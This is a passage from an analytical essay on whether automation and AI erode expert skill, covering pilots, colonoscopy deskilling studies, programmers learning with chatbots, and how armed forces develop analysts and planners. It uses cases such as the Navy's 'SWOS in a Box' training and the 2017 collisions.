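Relearning also depends on having people who can still teach. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army needed massed artillery less than it needed patrols and guards, so many gunners spent their tours on infantry, convoy and security duties. The Army called these "non-standard missions", the subject of Coombes's (2013) Canadian staff college thesis, *And Those Caissons Go Rolling Along*. In 2008 a group of commanders warned in *The King & I* that the artillery was losing its core skill, and described an "impending crisis" in its ability to support manoeuvre commanders, who lead the infantry and armoured units that call for artillery fire.

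That is a team skill. Observers locate the target, others calculate how to hit it, and a crew fires the gun, often close to friendly troops. An army draws its instructors from its own units, so the instructors lack practice too. A lieutenant who spends two tours guarding convoys has little gunnery experience to pass on as a captain training other lieutenants. The branch then has recruits learning from people who never became proficient, as well as gunners whose skills have faded.

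The worry persisted in *How are Field Artillery units addressing the concerns put forth* (2016), a military forum post by a National Guard battalion's senior sergeant. He had worked in fire support for 20 years and asked what other Guard units were doing about the problem. He said it began when the Army moved fire support specialists out of the headquarters batteries of artillery battalions. If he was right, the reorganisation contributed to the loss of skill, perhaps by separating the specialists from the people best able to train them.

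The gunners lost practice because the Army gave them other work, not because of automation. The evidence is also testimony from experienced soldiers, which is weaker than test scores from before and after. The case is still relevant because the skill faded while people kept their ranks, as can happen with automation.

### What the studies leave out

Few of these studies measure the kind of judgement that analysts and planners use. Tatel excluded tasks without a physical component. Arthur and colleagues included cognitive tasks but did not focus on perceptual skill, the ability to distinguish and classify things, which is much of an image analyst's work. They also list team skills as a subject for future research, and teams usually produce target files.

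The people in the experiments also differ from military experts. Many were beginners who trained until they met a set standard, which in some studies was a single attempt without error. An analyst with ten years' experience has practised far beyond that and may forget more slowly. But some of what an expert knows goes out of date. A planner who remembers everything about an opponent's air defences may still misjudge them after a year away if the opponent has changed how it uses them.

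The experiments studied people who had stopped doing a task altogether, but an officer who reviews a machine's plans every day still sees plans. That contact might preserve some skill, or it might only make the officer feel practised. An armed force could test this by giving the same officers flawed plans to check every few months, with the software switched off, and counting the errors they find.

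## Does routine work with an automated aid weaken unaided performance?

Airline pilots, doctors and programmers work with automated aids, much as an officer reviewing a machine's plans does. Researchers have tested some of them without these aids, and the results are mixed. Pilots struggled with some of the thinking that automation normally does for them, and programmers who had help from an AI learned less. In the best-known medical case, doctors' unaided performance fell soon after an AI was introduced, but it is still unclear whether the AI caused the decline.

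### Airline pilots

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, the flight director shows the pilot which way to steer, and the flight management computer holds the route and tracks the aircraft's position. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a NASA simulator with different combinations of these systems switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each flew with a copilot who carried out routine requests but never pointed out mistakes.

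The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well, though only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. When the group flew that way during the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 under full automation. A difference that small could be due to chance.

The pilots did worse at the mental work. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none had kept it up. Without the flight management computer, nearly all of them could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by more than 4,600 feet on average. They also had trouble recognising failed instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the system that announces such failures. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to do "flat-out intellectual work" to build a picture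 of the flight and keep it updated.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time when the autopilot was flying, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director. How often a pilot's mind wandered under automation was related to how well that pilot did the mental tasks without it. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they stay engaged while they supervise. For example, when the computer calculates a new point to begin the descent, the crew is supposed to make its own rough calculation. Pilots who do this, rather than only glancing at the computer's answer, are still practising navigation.

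The same could be true of an officer reviewing plans, but the evidence from the pilots is limited. The experiment had only 16 volunteers, and weak navigators may already have been more inclined to let their minds wander. Nobody had tested the pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the experiment could not show whether the weakness it found was a decline from their earlier performance.

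Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested a larger sample of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, who flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who land 16 or 17 times a month, flew it more accurately than long-haul pilots, who land two or three times. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

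This seems to contradict Casner's finding that hand-flying skill lasts. The most likely explanation is that Casner's team counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how closely pilots kept to the ideal path. Pilots can lose precision long before they make errors that large.

The main weakness of *Flying the Needles* is that airlines do not assign pilots to long-haul routes at random. Its evidence is also mostly about lack of practice, although its subtitle names automation as the cause. Pilots who land only twice a month would probably lose precision even in an aircraft without an autopilot.

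### Doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems now mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The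 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, and each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

If the AI caused the fall, experts can get noticeably worse at unaided detection within months. But the study was observational, and a lot else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, about half of which used AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that fatigue or shorter appointments could have lowered detection. The patients may also have differed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know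 why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had become worse at detecting adenomas on their own and the AI made up only part of the loss. The later patients may instead have had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection rates both with and without the AI. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

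Chance may also have played a part, because groups that score unusually high in one period tend to drop back in the next, whatever happens in between. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 percent, fell by 12 percentage points, while the two centres that started lowest fell by less. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. The doctors found about as many cancers and advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any extra growths they missed were probably less dangerous ones.

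Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. In an earlier experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an AI was helping, which gives this explanation some support. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall, for instance. They consider this harmful only if the institution fails to keep the skills it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. In their reply, the Polish team said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

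### Norway and Japan

Two later studies found no lasting harm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before the AI.

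Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the AI on other days, and that the effect fades once they stop using it. This would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

But the Norwegian trial is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. The AI did not help the experienced doctors, so they may have been ignoring it, in which case it could not have affected their skills much. Their results are also uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That phase came on average about a year and a half after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

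The Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers the three years after a single centre put AI in half of its examination rooms. Its doctors, like those in Poland, worked both with and without the AI during the same period. Across 4,712 examinations by 53 doctors, those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving unaided, and the weaker ones did not change. Pedersen's explanation would predict a fall in unaided performance here too.

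The Japanese patients examined with and without AI may not have been comparable, however. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of those examined without AI and 0.7 percent of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. If so, there may have been more to find in the patients examined without AI, which would have helped keep the unaided detection rate up.

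The three studies together do not establish that experienced doctors lose skill by working with AI. I would read them differently if the fall seen in Poland had appeared in a trial that randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI throughout, but nobody has reported such a trial. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give the Polish result more weight as evidence of weaker unaided performance, but they also say that it does not separate lost skill from changes in effort or patients.

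Even less is known about doctors who train with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that the AI helps trainees while it is on. The paper names trainees' later performance without the AI as the priority for research. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better results from doctors who had trained with AI, but they compared only six doctors.

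### Programmers learning a new tool

The best evidence on learners comes from programming, because researchers could randomly assign access to AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The developers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

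The developers who had the chatbot averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The chatbot group was not significantly faster. The group without the chatbot learned more even though four of its members ran out of time on the second task.

The largest gap was on debugging, or finding what is wrong with code, which is the part of the quiz closest to checking a machine's work. Developers without the chatbot had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by doing so.

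Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the chatbot group and sorted nearly all of its members by how they used it:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
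| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who used the chatbot to understand the library did about as well as those without it, or better. The worst scores came from people who kept asking the chatbot whether their code was right. This is a concern for any headquarters that plans to have officers check one AI's plan by asking another AI. But the groups were tiny, and because people chose how to use the chatbot, those who used it to understand the library may have been better learners to begin with.

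Random assignment makes the overall gap more convincing than the comparison between patterns of use. The experiment's main limit is its short duration. The session lasted about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so it measured a failure to form skill in one sitting. It doesn't show whether the chatbot users would have caught up within a week of using Trio at work.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about 35 percent of participants used AI when they were supposed to work without it. In the next pilot, about 25 percent still did so after explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. An armed force that wants to know how well its staff work unaided would need to supervise the test.

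### People who stop checking answers

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School studied office-style reasoning in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and a chatbot they could consult. Without telling participants, they set the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect.

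Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". It is a form of automation bias, so people who could have found the right answer alone may not have tried. But someone who works like this every day gets little practice. Mitchell and colleagues cite cognitive surrender as one of several ways that AI use might weaken the abilities oversight requires. Experiments would need to test the same people months later without the chatbot to find out whether it does lasting harm to their unaided performance.

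### When machines make people better

Go is the clearest case of people improving after a machine overtook them. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players in 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They found that the quality of human moves rose markedly after such programs appeared, and that players tried more previously unplayed moves. The study used a Go program to judge quality, so players who memorised the openings it rated highly would also have scored better, but the feared decline in play did not occur.

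Professional players compete without the program. They choose their own moves against an opponent who punishes mistakes, and can use a program afterwards to see what they should have done. This gives them extra feedback without reducing their practice.

The evidence from tutoring points the same way. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils studying mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than those without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answer. They did even better in practice, and the harm to exam scores largely disappeared, but they did no better on the exam than pupils who had no AI. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active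 learning* (2025), however, Kestin and colleagues found that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully scripted AI tutor as from a good class on the same material, though the test came soon afterwards.

Who makes the first attempt seems to matter most in these cases. Go players and the pupils who got hints had to try the problem themselves, while the pupils with the ordinary chatbot could copy an answer. Effort after the machine has answered can also help, as with the two programmers who questioned the chatbot about its code, but it is easier to skip. People also need to find out whether they were right. Programmers learn from fixing a program that crashes because they can see when it stops crashing.

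Colonoscopy is a difficult case partly because a missed adenoma produces no feedback, except perhaps a cancer years later. A laboratory tells the doctor whether a growth was an adenoma, but only if the doctor removed it. A doctor who has started to search less carefully may therefore have no way of noticing.

### Analysts who never learn the answer

Intelligence analysts are often in the same position as that doctor, or a worse one. If software fails to highlight a missile launcher and the analyst misses it too, the analyst may never find out. An assessment of a foreign leader's intentions can stay unresolved for years. Even the outcome may not show whether the analyst was right, because the leader may have changed course in response to events.

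Go players can treat a program's evaluation as the correct answer because the program is so much stronger than any person. Analysts can't treat an AI's assessment this way, because their job is to check it. The example of Go is therefore only partly encouraging for them. An analyst who writes a judgement before comparing it with the software's will get some useful practice. But if the software is the only source of feedback, the analyst will gradually learn to agree with it, even where it is wrong.

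Planning is more promising, at least in part. A simulation can show that half the fighters in a plan will run out of fuel, so the planner can learn from the mistake the same afternoon. Analysts could get similar feedback from old intelligence cases whose outcomes have since come to light, if they don't already know the outcomes. Neither simulations nor old cases would help much with judging how an opponent will react to something new.

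How staff use the software will probably matter as much as how often they use it. An analyst who edits an AI's draft of key judgments could still learn by questioning it, but this takes time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who used the chatbot well took 13 to 23 percent longer than those who let it write everything. An office could allow the extra time in peacetime, but a targeting cell with about a minute per decision probably couldn't.

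I expect experienced staff to lose their habits of searching before they lose their knowledge, which is the more hopeful reading of the Polish results. They might then recover quickly if the software failed, though perhaps not on the first day. The effect could be larger for analysts who use Maven on every shift, because the Polish doctors still had regular days without AI. The outlook for recruits is worse, because they may have no earlier habits to return to. The evidence for this comes from better experiments, though they studied pupils and programmers over much shorter periods.

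The Polish study also suggests that comparisons of people with machines can mislead. If staff have already grown used to an aid, their unaided scores may have fallen, which would make the aid look more useful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues think this may have inflated the measured benefits of AI in some medical trials. They could raise the question only because the clinics had records of how well doctors did before they began using AI. A headquarters that adopts new software without first testing its analysts and planners will have no such baseline.

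## Where do military experts come from, and what happens if junior work disappears?

Armed forces train nearly all of their own experts. A company that runs short of senior engineers can hire some from a rival, but an army can't hire a colonel who has spent 20 years planning air campaigns, because no other employer trains them. Most of the planners and commanders of the late 2030s and the 2040s will therefore come from today's lieutenants. If AI takes over the work they learn from, an armed force could go more than a decade without noticing a shortage, and would then need about as long to correct it.

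### Promotion from within

The National Audit Office's *Ensuring sufficient skilled military personnel* (2018) describes the British version of this system as a "base-fed" model, which recruits people into the lowest ranks and develops their skills. In January 2018 Britain had 137,300 trained regulars, 5.7 percent fewer than it needed, but the gaps were much larger among engineers, pilots and intelligence analysts. The Ministry of Defence listed 102 "pinch-point" trades that were short of people and expected to end the shortages in only six within five years. The National Audit Office blamed the shortages mainly on recruitment and retention, and found the base-fed model had not closed the gaps quickly enough.

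The US Army took about 10 years to turn a lieutenant into a major, according to *Army Officer Shortages*, a 2006 Congressional Research Service report. Majors do much of the detailed planning in a headquarters, so this is a reasonable estimate of how long it takes to develop a planner. The report gives 14 years for graduates of a military academy or a university officer programme, presumably because it counts their time as cadets. Lieutenant colonels, who usually command battalions, had served about 17 years or more, and generals have usually served well over 20.

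These are times to promotion, and some officers become competent sooner while others never do. How long an intelligence analyst needs is less clear, because no promotion marks the point when an analyst knows a country's air defences well.

In *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, published by Just Security, a former US deputy assistant secretary of defence describes starting the job with about 25 years' experience. They had up to 13 meetings between 8 am and 4 pm, and often their only chance to read the papers for a meeting was on the walk there. Someone in that position can check a recommendation only against what they already know.

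Military and intelligence organizations can recruit some experts from outside. Armed forces commission doctors and lawyers from civilian life, and intelligence agencies can hire civilian analysts in mid-career. Armed forces can also recall reservists, but this moves existing experts around without adding new ones. When the US Army returned about 800 reserve officers to active duty in 2005, its reserves were already short of captains and majors.

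### How junior work teaches

Suppose a junior analyst reports that a convoy is carrying missile launchers. A supervisor sends the draft back because some fuel trucks look similar from above and the only other report of launchers comes from a source who has been wrong before. The analyst looks again, defends one point and gives up another. After a few hundred drafts like this, analysts start to raise the supervisor's objections themselves before submitting their work.

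If an AI writes the draft, much of this exchange can disappear even though the supervisor still reviews the result. The supervisor's objections are now to the AI's reasoning, and the junior analyst can answer them by asking the AI for another version. The analyst still sees as many finished reports as before but defends few of them.

There is some evidence that junior staff learn from working near experienced people. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites research by Emanuel and colleagues on a large American company that closed its offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code. Because the company's decisions changed who sat together, this is better evidence than a comparison of people who sought out mentors with people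 who didn't. Intelligence analysts may depend on a mentor's criticism even more than programmers do, because their assessments can't be tested the way code can.

Commanders need what Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that this ability is partly talent but develops through education, operational experience and repeated practice of independent judgement. On this view, officers get that practice when they make a decision and then compare it with the machine's, but not when they only approve the machine's decision. Defence Connect's article *From aye, aye to AI* makes a similar point about doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight. Officers who work out what doctrine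 requires in a particular case have to reconstruct the circumstances, but they can get a yes or no from a language model without doing so.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which forces rely on a few similar AI systems and lose the variety of views that helps people recognise deception and surprise. This could affect training as well as command. If a whole generation of officers learned from the same system, they might all miss the same errors, and adding a second reviewer would help less than it does now. This theoretical argument explains how AI could stunt judgement, but experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

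Some junior work, such as reformatting slides, teaches very little. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which models how firms produce senior staff, separates tasks that an AI tool does reliably from those where people can't trust its output. In the model, juniors become experts only by practising the tasks the tool does unreliably, because practising the others gives them a fluency that the tool already supplies. The paper proposes giving juniors some of the hard cases to do unaided and accepting that they will do them less well.

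Automating the tedious work and keeping the instructive part is appealing for armed forces, but the two may be harder to separate than the model assumes. Watching uneventful drone video, for example, is tedious but also teaches recruits what normal activity looks like.

### When the best experts need fewer juniors

Ide's economic model shows how automation could weaken expertise even if every beginner still found a job. The model is about tacit knowledge, or practical skill that nobody can fully write down.

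Everyone in the model lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. An expert needs N routine tasks done to produce anything. Machines can do I of these tasks, and do them better than novices can, so the expert hires novices for the remaining N − I. Output is q × m^I × h^(N−I), where q is the expert's skill, m is a machine's productivity and h is a novice's. A novice who works alongside an expert absorbs the expert's tacit knowledge and begins the next period exactly as skilled as that expert was.

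There are as many novices as experts, but each working expert needs more than one novice. So only the most skilled experts, a share of 1/(N − I), can hire novices.

Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert's work involves five routine tasks. If machines can do one of the tasks, each working expert needs four novices, so the best 25 experts train all the novices. If machines can do three, each expert needs only two, so the novices are spread across 50 experts. All 100 novices are still employed, but the best 25 experts train only half of them. The other half learn from experts ranked 26th to 50th and have less to pass on when they train novices themselves.

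Output rises as soon as the machines arrive, because they do the routine tasks better and 25 more experts are at work. Growth then slows, because the best methods spread to fewer people. Novices would pay to keep their places with the best mentors, but they have no savings, and lenders can't verify or repossess tacit knowledge. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less necessary.

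Ide also says automation could have the opposite effect if it saves the best experts enough supervision time to run more projects at once and train more novices. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss of training places better, though he acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of novices moving from better mentors to worse ones.

The model's account of mentors applies to armed forces, but its account of wages does not, because personnel offices assign people to posts and recruits can't bid for them. If the best targeting cell in an army can run with 20 people, few juniors will pass through it, and the rest will learn somewhere else. Armed forces should have a stronger reason to train people than most companies, because they keep the people they train for years and benefit from their skills. But the head of a targeting cell, who would have to slow the work down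 to teach, usually moves to another post within a few years and sees little of that benefit.

The model also assumes that novices copy their mentors perfectly and that all routine tasks teach equally well, though Ide relaxes these assumptions in extensions. If machines took over only slide-making and filing, armed forces might lose very little expertise.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that if fewer juniors gain deep experience, fewer people can later evaluate AI output, so each check costs more. Organisations then stop making checks that used to be worth the cost. The paper warns that high-stakes fields may look stable while this happens, because their current experts are still there.

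### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

Civilian data suggest that junior work is shrinking in occupations exposed to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the least exposed. Employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing many more.

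The losses are concentrated in jobs that rely on knowledge documented in textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers has risen in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. This is roughly what we would expect from Ide's argument, with demand growing for expertise that fewer people get the chance to acquire.

It is less certain that AI is responsible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before AI was widely used, and that their payroll sample shows larger gaps than national surveys do. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a decline among the youngest workers in public survey data up to September 2026, but its size depends on how the comparison is made. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises work by Iscenko and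 Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. A general hiring slowdown hits young people hardest because they are the ones looking for first jobs.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports an experiment in which managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new junior employee when the task was complex. They also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff.

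In interviews for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), senior software engineers described using AI to do the small jobs they used to hand to beginners. One had let many junior engineers go and saw no measurable effect on productivity. None would be expected within a year or so, because the harm comes later, when the firm needs new seniors. At a large company with formal training programmes, however, juniors still received work regardless of what was most productive at the time.

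Armed forces resemble that large company more than the firm that let its juniors go, because governments set the number of recruits and a section chief cannot replace a lieutenant with software. The civilian figures are therefore poor evidence that military intake is about to shrink, and a weak market for young graduates may even make recruiting easier. The figures are more relevant to defence contractors and civilian analysts. For people in uniform, the more likely danger is that recruits keep arriving but software does the work their predecessors learned from.

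### Twenty recruits a year

A hypothetical example shows how long a shortage can stay hidden. Suppose a force takes in 20 recruits a year for a specialism such as target analysis. Each becomes an expert after 12 years and serves for another five, so the force has 100 experts at any time. The force halves the intake to 10 in year 0 and restores it to 20 in year 15.

| Year | Recruits joining per year | New experts per year | Total experts |
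|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 0 (intake halved) | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 15 (intake restored) | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| 17 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 27 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 29 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| 32 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

For 12 years the number of experts does not change, and the policy appears only to save money. The number then halves within five years. When the force restores the intake in year 15, it still has 70 experts, but it loses another 20 because the people who should have replaced them never joined. The number then stays at 50 for ten years. Even if the force had restored the intake in year 12, when the first loss appeared, the number would still have fallen to 50 by year 17, and recovery would have started only in year 24.

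Recovery could be slower than the table shows, because experts also teach. Before the cut, there are 240 trainees and 100 experts, or 2.4 trainees per expert. In year 27, there are again 240 trainees but only 50 experts, or 4.8 trainees per expert.

Keeping experts longer is the quickest remedy, since ten new experts a year who each serve ten years also add up to 100. The example assumes that nobody leaves early, fails to learn or changes specialism. Real forces lose people in these ways, so they must recruit more to get the same number of experts, but the delay is the same.

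AI could produce the same loss without any cut in recruitment. If 20 people a year keep joining but only half do the work that teaches the skill, the staffing figures will still show 100 experts in year 17, when there are really 50.

Something similar happened to the US Army after the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Army needed about 4,300 new officers a year to sustain its planned size. From 1991 to 1999 it took in between 3,605 and 4,218 a year, about 11 percent too few overall. It also forced out more than 10,000 lieutenants and captains or paid them to leave. In 2006 it expected to be short 2,195 majors the following year and more than 3,000 officers a year until at least 2013.

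The low intake caused only part of the shortage. The Congressional Research Service attributes most of it to a reorganisation that created 3,635 extra posts for captains and majors. The two causes are connected, because a force that can't hire majors has to fill new posts with people who joined a decade earlier.

The Army responded partly by promoting almost everyone. In 2005, it promoted 97.7 percent of captains to major when they were first considered, against a goal of 80 percent, and some analysts worried about the quality of the officer corps. An armed force short of people who can work without AI might likewise fill senior posts on schedule with officers who had never learned to do so.

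### Compact discs for ship's officers

In 2003 the US Navy stopped sending its new surface warfare officers, who drive and fight its ships, to a 16-week course ashore. Instead, it sent them straight to their ships with the curriculum on compact discs, known as "SWOS in a Box" after the school's initials. After about a year at sea, they attended a three-week course. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) describes these changes in an appendix.

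According to Wills's *Circles in Surface Warfare Training*, the Navy hoped to save $15 million or more a year, keep more officers in the service and get them qualified sooner. Supporters of the change suggested that officers would always learn more at sea than in a classroom. But a new officer had to study the discs while running a division of sailors, and had to find someone on board with time to help.

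Wills describes a 2009 Naval Postgraduate School study of 733 officers who took a test when they arrived for the three-week course. Their scores varied with their ship type, fleet and education, but nearly all of these differences disappeared after classroom teaching. The officers felt ill-prepared to lead their divisions. In 2010 Admiral John Harvey told Congress that the programme was a "flat-out failure".

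The Navy added a three-week introductory course in 2008 and replaced it with an eight-week one in 2012. In 2014 it created another course for officers about to start their second posting at sea. The Navy had taken 11 years to rebuild a sequence of formal schooling for junior officers.

These officers did plenty of junior work but received too little teaching, because the people on a busy ship who could have corrected them had other duties. Their experience shows that beginners need correction as well as work to become experts. AI poses a different risk, which is that recruits will be taught but have too little junior work to do.

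### What the collision reviews blamed

In 2017, US Navy ships in the western Pacific had three collisions and ran aground once. Two of the collisions, involving the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain, killed 17 sailors. In an article on the collisions, the military news site Task & Purpose emphasizes the 2003 closure of an officer training course, after which officers went to sea without formal training.

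The Navy's own review found many causes. Crews broke basic rules of seamanship and did not use radar and other tools they had. Lookouts performed badly, and people on watch were tired. Ships based in Japan had too many missions and too little time to train, and their headquarters had come to accept the risk.

The U.S. Navy review team found that new officers relied too heavily on learning on the job, whose quality depended on the ship and its captain. The restored basic course taught only about half of the fundamentals they needed. But neither the chapter on individual training nor the appendix on the school attributes the collisions to the 2003 closure. In a passage about the enlisted sailors who plot a ship's position and watch its radar, the chapter does say that cuts to formal schools had contributed to a decline in knowledge.

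The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause of the McCain collision was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Sailors had transferred steering control from one station to another without realising it. Three key people on watch were on loan from another ship, and nobody had trained them on the differences between the two ships.

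There are good reasons to doubt that the closure was the main cause. Most of the newest officers at sea in 2017 would have taken the restored course. The review also cites more than 1,600 assessments of merchant mariners, who had never used the Navy's discs. In those assessments, 36 percent turned to port when a collision was imminent, which the review lists as a sign of poor seamanship, and 35 percent could not tune their radar properly.

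The closure probably did leave a gap in officers' skills, though, which persisted as they were promoted. The review recommended extra teaching in radar plotting and electronic charts for officers who had qualified without initial classroom training. Some of them could have had 14 years' service by then, and new officers were supposed to learn from them on the job.

Two other findings apply to any force worried about its supply of experts. All four ships had passed their navigation certifications, so the Navy's own checks had not detected the weakness. And for about ten years the Navy had assigned more new officers to ships than it had posts for, so that enough would stay to fill senior jobs. These officers had to share opportunities to practise, and many moved on just as they were about to become proficient. A force that tries to make up for a lost generation by recruiting a larger one could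 have the same problem.

### Could simulators and AI tutors train experts faster?

The twelve years are partly due to how armed forces organise careers. Junior officers spend much of their time on administration, and some never face the emergencies they most need to practise. A simulator can put an officer through ten near-collisions in an afternoon. An AI tutor could question every recruit's draft, which no human mentor has time to do. The Harvard physics students in the earlier experiment learned well from an AI tutor.

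In one encouraging example, the Navy introduced a 26-week course in December 2016 for engineering technicians on its littoral combat ships, a class of small warship. Students learn the machinery by moving through a virtual ship. The first student finished in 13 weeks, and the U.S. Navy review describes reports from the fleet on the course's graduates as extremely positive. One student is weak evidence, but halving the training time seems plausible for machinery that behaves in known ways.

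Faster training would help a force recover from a shortage. In the example of 20 recruits a year, if everyone who joined from year 15 onwards became an expert in 8 years instead of 12, recovery would begin in year 23 instead of year 27. The force would be back to 100 experts by about year 26, because the faster recruits would become experts at the same time as the last of the slower ones.

Simulators work best where designers know how the real thing behaves, so they are less useful for learning to judge an opponent. An AI tutor trained on the same data as the software that intelligence analysts will later check may teach them to overlook that software's errors. Old intelligence cases would be safer material, but experienced people have to choose them and explain what the analysts of the time missed.

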